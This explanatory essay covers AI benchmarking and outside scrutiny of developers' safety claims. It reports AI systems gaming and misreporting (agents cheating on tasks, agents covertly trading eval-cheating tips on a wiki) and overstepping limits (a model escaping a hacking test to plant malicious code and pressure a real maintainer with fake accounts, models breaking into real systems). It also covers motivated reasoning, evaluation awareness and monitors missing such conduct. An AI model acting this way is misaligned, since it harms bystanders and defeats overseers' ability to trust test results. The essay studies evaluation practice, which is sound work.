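In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were highlighted by only one developer, and 39% for only one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements they analysed, but the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16%. A customer comparing models from two companies will often find few benchmarks for which both published scores.

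Developers also write some of these tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A developer may have good reasons to write a new test, especially to measure abilities that older tests don't cover, but it also decides what counts as doing well.

Baack and colleagues argue that developers now use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to provide standard measurements. The counts fit that view, but some of the variety in benchmarks has innocent causes. A model that produces images needs different tests from one that writes code, and developers have to replace tests that every model passes. Nobody outside a company knows which scores it left out, so the researchers couldn't check whether those scores were worse.

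None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, so someone who reads only the announcement will see nothing about how the model might cause harm. Developers may still have run such tests, because the researchers looked only at press releases and blog posts, and companies usually put safety results in system cards.

### The same test for every model

An outside tester can remove many of these differences by putting every model through the same protocol and publishing all the results. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker that does this, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The company's researchers wrote 17 benchmarks for it and run them on new models as they come out.

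One of these benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario where an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

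Of the 20 models ranked, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7, in 50.9%.

Small differences near the top may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A model's developer is also a poor guide to how often it cheats, since one Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in almost eight times as many.

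Customers would have struggled to compile this ranking from the developers' own announcements, because each company would have written its own scenarios and defined cheating differently. Google would also have had little reason to publish a rate of 62.8%.

Gray Swan's rates can be compared with one another but not with another tester's, because testers define cheating differently. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan also counts an agent that reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal. Testers also detect cheating differently. UK AISI has an AI model read the records of each attempt, but the model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This should be more reliable for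 the planted loopholes, but it is presumably less informative about others.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the industry it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the tracker. Faisal reports that the company funds its own public tests, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It has published at least one very poor result for Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% failure rate on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

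Gray Swan releases detailed results for each model but keeps the test items private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't simply rerun the tests the way Epoch reran GPQA Diamond. The tracker's scores are harder to reproduce than the developers' scores, although they are easier to compare.

### Whether the test measures what the reader needs

A score can be reproducible and comparable but still of little use to readers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes a definition of a benchmark as test data and a metric that people treat as "representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to represent.

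According to Baack and colleagues, GPQA Diamond was designed for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check. Developers now cite it as evidence of general knowledge and reasoning, although 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. Even if outsiders confirm a model's score, someone who needs help with employment law learns very little from it.

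Developers' descriptions of the tests can also be misleading. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a coding test, but only 54% of the announcements in the 2025 data presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once labeled it "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Some test questions have wrong official answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong, whoever runs the test. More than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published its review.

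ARC Prize says that the games in its ARC-AGI-3 test have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world problems. It also says that a perfect score is not proof of human-level general intelligence.

The cheating test is probably the most relevant of these to a retailer choosing a model for its refund agent, since splitting a refund to get around the limit is much the same kind of shortcut. But the retailer might worry more about customers who hide instructions to the agent in their complaints. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test for that, so the retailer might choose a different model.

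## What do outsiders find when they check a developer's safety claims?

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by running the benchmark again, but they can't check a claim like "the risk of a catastrophe is very low" that way, because a developer reaches it by combining test results, staff opinions and assumptions about how a catastrophe might happen. They have to ask for the evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion. The evaluation organisation METR did this for Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026.

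### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February report had a section on automated research and development (R&D). If AI systems could do research without people, dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, might develop faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

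Anthropic's argument started from AI research, the field it understands best. It believed Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. It also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate research on biological weapons either. It therefore considered the risk low for the time being.

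Anthropic couldn't tell from its evals of autonomous work whether Opus 4.6 was close to being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, because the model had already reached the top of most of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

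METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if every respondent chose "unlikely", they could all have thought the model had nearly an even chance of replacing a junior colleague by the summer. METR called this a significant issue, its term for one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion.

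Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model after thinking it over. METR rated this follow-up a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure. Still, the follow-up could only make the result less worrying, because nobody went back to ask the other eleven whether they had been too relaxed.

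One of the five never gave a new answer. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who believed the model fell short. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue too. An accurate summary would have been that 15 of the 16 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer the question. The missing answer matters because that person's first response had pointed toward higher risk.

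The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level in Anthropic's policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues.

METR was more worried about whether people can answer such questions at all. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools from people who had spent little time with the model. A bigger survey wouldn't solve this, because adding respondents doesn't correct a misjudgment they share.

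METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation did not rule out the dangers Anthropic had described. If people chose only the direction of the research, while AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, AI progress could still speed up enormously and bring those dangers. METR also wanted an explicit case for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields, although it thought the assumption was probably right.

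### True and supported conclusions

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own evals of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original risk report.

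METR judged Anthropic's conclusion to be true but poorly supported by the evidence offered for it.

Suppose the refund agent's vendor claims that the agent almost never pays impostors, and its evidence is that 16 employees think so. A retailer learns that other shops have used the agent for a year without trouble, and buys it. The purchase is sensible, but the retailer has no more reason than before to believe the vendor's claims about its next agent, because the employees might well have given the same answers about a worse one.

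The distinction matters most before a release. METR's outside evidence included months of public use, which could not yet exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release Opus 4.6, so the company's own evidence had to justify the decision. METR also limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, which excluded the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance becomes less useful as models approach the threshold.

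METR expected Anthropic to correct two omissions in the report, the missing answer and the word "modest". The survey had used that word to describe the improvements to the model's harness, and leaving it out slightly overstated the result. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed both corrections and dropped those two objections. It kept the others because the corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal faster progress earlier, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

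### An early-warning threshold

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

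The threshold for automated research had also changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July, which has two conditions. AI capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than, say, more computing power. This threshold covers acceleration short of full automation, whose omission METR had pointed out in February, though METR's review may not have been the reason for the change.

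Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. For the review, METR received a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data.

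These two judgments are compatible. A model should cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, or the warning comes too late. But a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would miss their disagreement about whether the model had already crossed the threshold.

METR's estimate of the speed-up shows why it settled on "plausible". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a companion study of Anthropic's research in October, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two. The estimate also applies to some months after the July cut-off, and the speed-up may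 have been smaller at the cut-off itself.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. She concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. In a financial filing from the same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders will struggle to decide who is right.

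In February, METR's criticisms of the survey did not change the conclusion, because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 was well short of automating research. Six months later, the judgment was close enough that the quality of the evidence could determine the conclusion.

METR's review of the misalignment section was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument by reading it, but they are unlikely to find behaviour that the company hasn't noticed without testing the model.

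### Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

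In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human rejected the code, and the investigators found no real-world harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions during the institute's tests, though less serious ones.

The institute accepted part of the responsibility, according to The Record, saying that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree" but that the model's conduct was still more severe than it had anticipated. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. An ordinary customer's model would also have had its safeguards on. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in normal use, but it shows that the model will do it in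 some conditions.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated and therefore part of the exercise. If that had been an honest mistake, the model should have stopped when given better information. At UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

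After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

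Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Their evidence comes largely from the model's own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour, but the attacks in the replays happened whether or not that interpretation is right.

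### Had Anthropic's own tests shown this?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

Similar conduct had already occurred in other tests without Anthropic noticing. In July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evals and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, of about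 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

An outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had better grounds than in the UK AISI case for thinking its targets were simulated, although Anthropic suspects that it explained away signs that they were real.

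So Anthropic knew about the tendencies and had at least one record of similar conduct six months before the UK test, but nobody had recognised what the record contained. The company admits that its work on monitoring had left out evals, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. More monitoring might not have been enough. Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

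UK AISI suspected that training had rewarded the model too strongly for completing tasks, but it lacked the training information needed to check. Anthropic was better placed to investigate, and deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack outside systems to complete a task, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the suspicion that flawed training tasks contribute to such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they caused these incidents.

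### Whether newer models are safer

UK AISI also tested whether the incident was a one-off by running eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises it had built. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the others in 8% or fewer. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

These good results may not show how the newer models behave outside a test. The newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it can make a good result hard to interpret because the model may be behaving well only for the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the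 company believes.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or evaluation awareness explained the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Awareness also complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

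Anthropic's own simulations gave more cause for concern about the newer model than the institute's tests did. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that this test does not predict real-world behaviour. The institute's 0.3% comes from different scenarios, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only that figure would probably be too optimistic.

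### Do companies act on outside findings?

In response to the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking evals of unreleased models, built a system that can stop a model that tries to escape a test, and asked its testing partners to adopt stricter rules. Such a public response seems unusual. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence that companies act on what outside evaluators find.

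The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings about leading models and selected 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding.

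They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments didn't do much more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The true share of serious findings that led to a change is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without saying who had found the problem, would count as not having responded. For instance, if the testers hired to attack Claude Code's auto mode had published their findings and Anthropic had fixed the problems without crediting them, the study would have recorded no response. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest reports before the study came out in November.

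Anthropic's response to the UK incident would probably meet the study's standard, because the company described specific safeguards and named the incident that prompted them. The expected corrections to the February risk report probably would not, because they changed the description of a survey and left the model and its safeguards unchanged.

The study also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures that would require AI companies to respond to findings and let someone check the fixes. If companies had to answer every serious finding, the public could at least tell which problems they had quietly fixed and which they had left alone.

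## Why can a developer's own assessment not settle whether to believe it?

METR had its own evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, so it could agree that the risk was very low without relying on Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. Most readers of a risk report or system card have only the document. They may be fairly sure that nobody at the company is lying and still not know how much to believe.

The argument for doubt has five steps:

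1. The developer chooses what to test, when to stop, how to read the results and what to publish.
2. It gains from a favourable result.
3. Readers can't see what it left out.
4. So readers might well have seen a favourable report even if the model were unsafe.
5. A report that would probably have looked favourable either way is weak evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

None of these steps depends on the developer being dishonest. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* gives an extreme example from 1937, when an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had tested the medicine's appearance, fragrance and flavour, but not whether it was safe to drink. It could have reported those test results truthfully, yet the medicine contained what was essentially antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

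### How honest choices add up

AI developers test for many things, but they can't test for everything. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude showed when it broke into real companies' systems during hacking evals. The company had not hidden a bad result, because it had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

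Developers also decide when to stop checking a result. A surprisingly bad score prompts someone to check the grader, as an Anthropic researcher did when Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, but a pleasing score from an equally faulty grader may go unchecked. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey covered only the people who had given worrying answers. Each of these checks was reasonable, but checks like these correct only the mistakes that produce unwelcome results.

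The developer also interprets the results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. The newest of the three models involved had stopped once it realised its target was real, and Anthropic called this a reason for cautious optimism.

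Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, and now described the break-ins as misalignment. It wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. The newest model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

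There is no sign that the July interpretation was insincere, and Anthropic had hurried to inform the public. But it was also the more comfortable interpretation for Anthropic, and outsiders could hardly have corrected it without access to the models and most of the transcripts.

No developer can publish everything. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold information, but readers usually can't tell whether a developer redacted something for one of these reasons or because it was embarrassing.

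The developer's incentive matters because it biases all these choices in the same direction. A tester with nothing at stake would also miss some findings and leave others out, but those findings would be about as likely to be good news as bad.

### A worked example

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a favourable report should count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe enough for some purpose. The developer then reports that the model passed its safety test, which a safe model would pass 95% of the time.

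In a group of 100 imaginary models, 80 are safe and 20 are not. Of the safe models, 76 pass. If unsafe models pass 70% of the time, 14 of them pass, and the chance that a passing model is safe is 76/(76 + 14), or about 84%. If unsafe models pass only 20% of the time, 4 of them pass, and the chance rises to 76/(76 + 4), or 95%.

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance the model is safe, after a pass | Chance the model is safe, after a failure |
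|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 40% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |

In the top row, safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so the test can't distinguish them. In the middle row, a pass changes the reader's belief that the model is safe by only four percentage points. The developer could truthfully report that "the model passed our safety test" in all three cases, so the reader can't tell from that statement which case applies.

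The developer may know which row applies, but the reader usually doesn't. A reader who thinks the 70% and 20% figures are equally likely should use their average, 45%, and a pass then raises the chance that the model is safe to 89%. A developer with good reason to believe that its test is the strict one can justifiably be 95% sure that the model is safe, so the two can honestly disagree about the same result.

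Selective reporting can make a strict test lenient. Suppose the company has five tests, each of which an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, and its report describes only one, which the model passed. Perhaps the staff left out the others because they sincerely believed those tests were badly designed. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A safe model almost always passes at least one, so the published pass raises the reader's belief that the model is safe only to about 86%.

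If the company published all five results, the tests would be much stronger evidence. A safe model would pass at least four 98% of the time, and an unsafe model less than 1% of the time. Real safety tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but readers would still learn much more from the full set.

### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies sponsor many trials of their own products, and other people run trials too, so medical researchers have been able to compare the two. Nobody has made a similar comparison between thousands of safety claims by AI developers and independent checks.

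*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

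| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

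If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated this evidence moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions low quality.

The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment), and the reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks for bias. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that those checks miss. One of the reviewers, Lisa Bero, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases".

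A sponsor can influence a trial's result before it starts by choosing what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, where most of the industry-funded ones compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Each of these trials could be flawless without testing whether a competitor's drug works better.

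Sponsors can also draw conclusions that their results don't support. If results and conclusions agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, the ratio of 0.83 would mean they agreed in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. METR similarly complained that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report didn't support the conclusion. Readers of a system card should therefore give more weight to the scores than to the developer's summary of them.

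Some of the extra good results in the Cochrane findings may be real, because companies may choose to sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. The pattern is also less clear in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of surgical research. Five found a significant link between sponsorship and favourable outcomes. The other six, including the only two that searched for trials systematically, did not.

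Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for internal AI evals. A developer has at least as much control over an internal eval as a sponsor has over a drug trial, and often more, since many sponsors only provide the money. Medicine also has protections that internal AI evals generally lack. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* mentions mandatory study registries, which make it harder to hide a trial, and stricter limits on conflicts of interest. But outsiders can rerun a public AI benchmark in days, while a clinical trial can take years. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, it found no significant inflation in the reported scores.

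The drug evidence is therefore more relevant to safety claims than to benchmark scores, but it is weakest on harms, the outcome most like a safety claim. Cochrane describes the harms results as similar in sponsored and other studies, but the range of 0.64 to 2.93 allows for a large bias in either direction.

Even where the bias is clear, it is moderate. A doctor who ignored every sponsored trial would miss a lot of good evidence, and someone who ignores every system card probably does too.

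### What insiders know

Developers can reply that they know more about their models than anyone else. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. Almost no other developer could run an investigation on that scale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and their training data. An outsider with access only to the public product could not have done any of this.

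A developer's private knowledge makes its assessment more likely to be right, but doesn't help readers judge whether it is. Sharing that knowledge with outsiders doesn't always produce agreement. METR and Anthropic still disagreed about the early-warning threshold after METR had seen much of Anthropic's confidential data.

Developers also miss things their own models do. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking eval and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI didn't find out until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

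### Reputation and liability

A company that makes false claims can lose customers and face lawsuits, which is a good reason to trust claims that customers can check. If a coding agent is worse than advertised, programmers will notice within days, as they did with Claude Code.

The threat is weaker when the fault is hard to see. Forum AI compares AI users to Americans buying canned meat around 1900, who couldn't tell good beef from bad through a sealed can and often couldn't trace an illness to a particular product. Similarly, a chatbot's slight political bias might become noticeable only after dozens of conversations, or only to some users.

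Forum AI also cites Boeing, whose employees did some safety oversight for the US aviation regulator. The company withheld critical information about new flight control software on its 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later paid more than $2.5 billion in settlements, but the prospect of such a penalty hadn't prevented the crashes.

Forum AI's examples are all disasters, so they can't show how often self-testing fails. They leave out the much larger number of industries in which companies tested their own products and nothing went wrong. But the Boeing case does show that a large penalty doesn't always deter a company that thinks a problem will stay hidden. It is also easier to punish a company for a false statement than for a test it never ran.

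### Admissions against interest

Readers can usually believe a company that reports bad news about itself, because it has little reason to invent any. Anthropic's July disclosure of three incidents is a good example. In the most serious, Claude gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic might have kept the incidents secret indefinitely, but it published them a week after it began its search.

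OpenAI had less chance of keeping its incident quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and was already investigating. Still, OpenAI disclosed its role quickly. Forlini reports that it found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

Bayes' rule explains why an admission is much more informative than silence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a company's models have caused a serious incident. The company has a 50% chance of finding and disclosing an incident if one occurred, and a 1% chance of announcing one by mistake if none did. An announcement raises the chance that a serious incident occurred from 20% to 93%, but silence lowers it only to 11%.

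In September, outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating on the evals OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the incident.

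In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. This may well have been true, since Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman described the agents' messages on outside websites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The update also mentioned that models had used public text-sharing sites during the attack, but hardly anyone could have guessed from it that OpenAI's agents had made thousands of edits to somebody else's website.

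Other investigators then looked for more sites by matching usernames and strings of text from the wiki with messages elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups. Reuters couldn't verify each count, but every investigator it spoke to had found more than ten further sites. One counted 18 and another 23.

A month before these discoveries, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argued that the public knew about the July incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Outsiders did uncover the wiki incident, but they were lucky, because the agents had left their messages in public and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Outsiders would have no such evidence of misbehaviour inside a company's own network.

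OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled ones it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. The second argument was reasonable. Nolan notes that no US law required disclosure, while the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls.

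A legal duty to report incidents would make a company's silence better evidence that none had occurred, but The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when the company knows about the incident. A company that looks less carefully has less to report. Even Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins.

### Results that anyone can reproduce

Readers can check some results without trusting the developer. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, and a company that expects this has a strong reason to get its numbers right. Developers can also publish the records behind a judgment. Anthropic released the transcript of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. Readers can judge whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation was reasonable.

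But they can't repeat most of the other work. Anthropic's reruns needed the model without its usual safeguards, and its search needed records that only the company has. Safety claims about unreleased models are the hardest to reproduce, because outsiders don't have the model at all.

A result can also be reproducible and beside the point. Any chemist could have confirmed the flavour of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

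### Can companies outsource evaluation?

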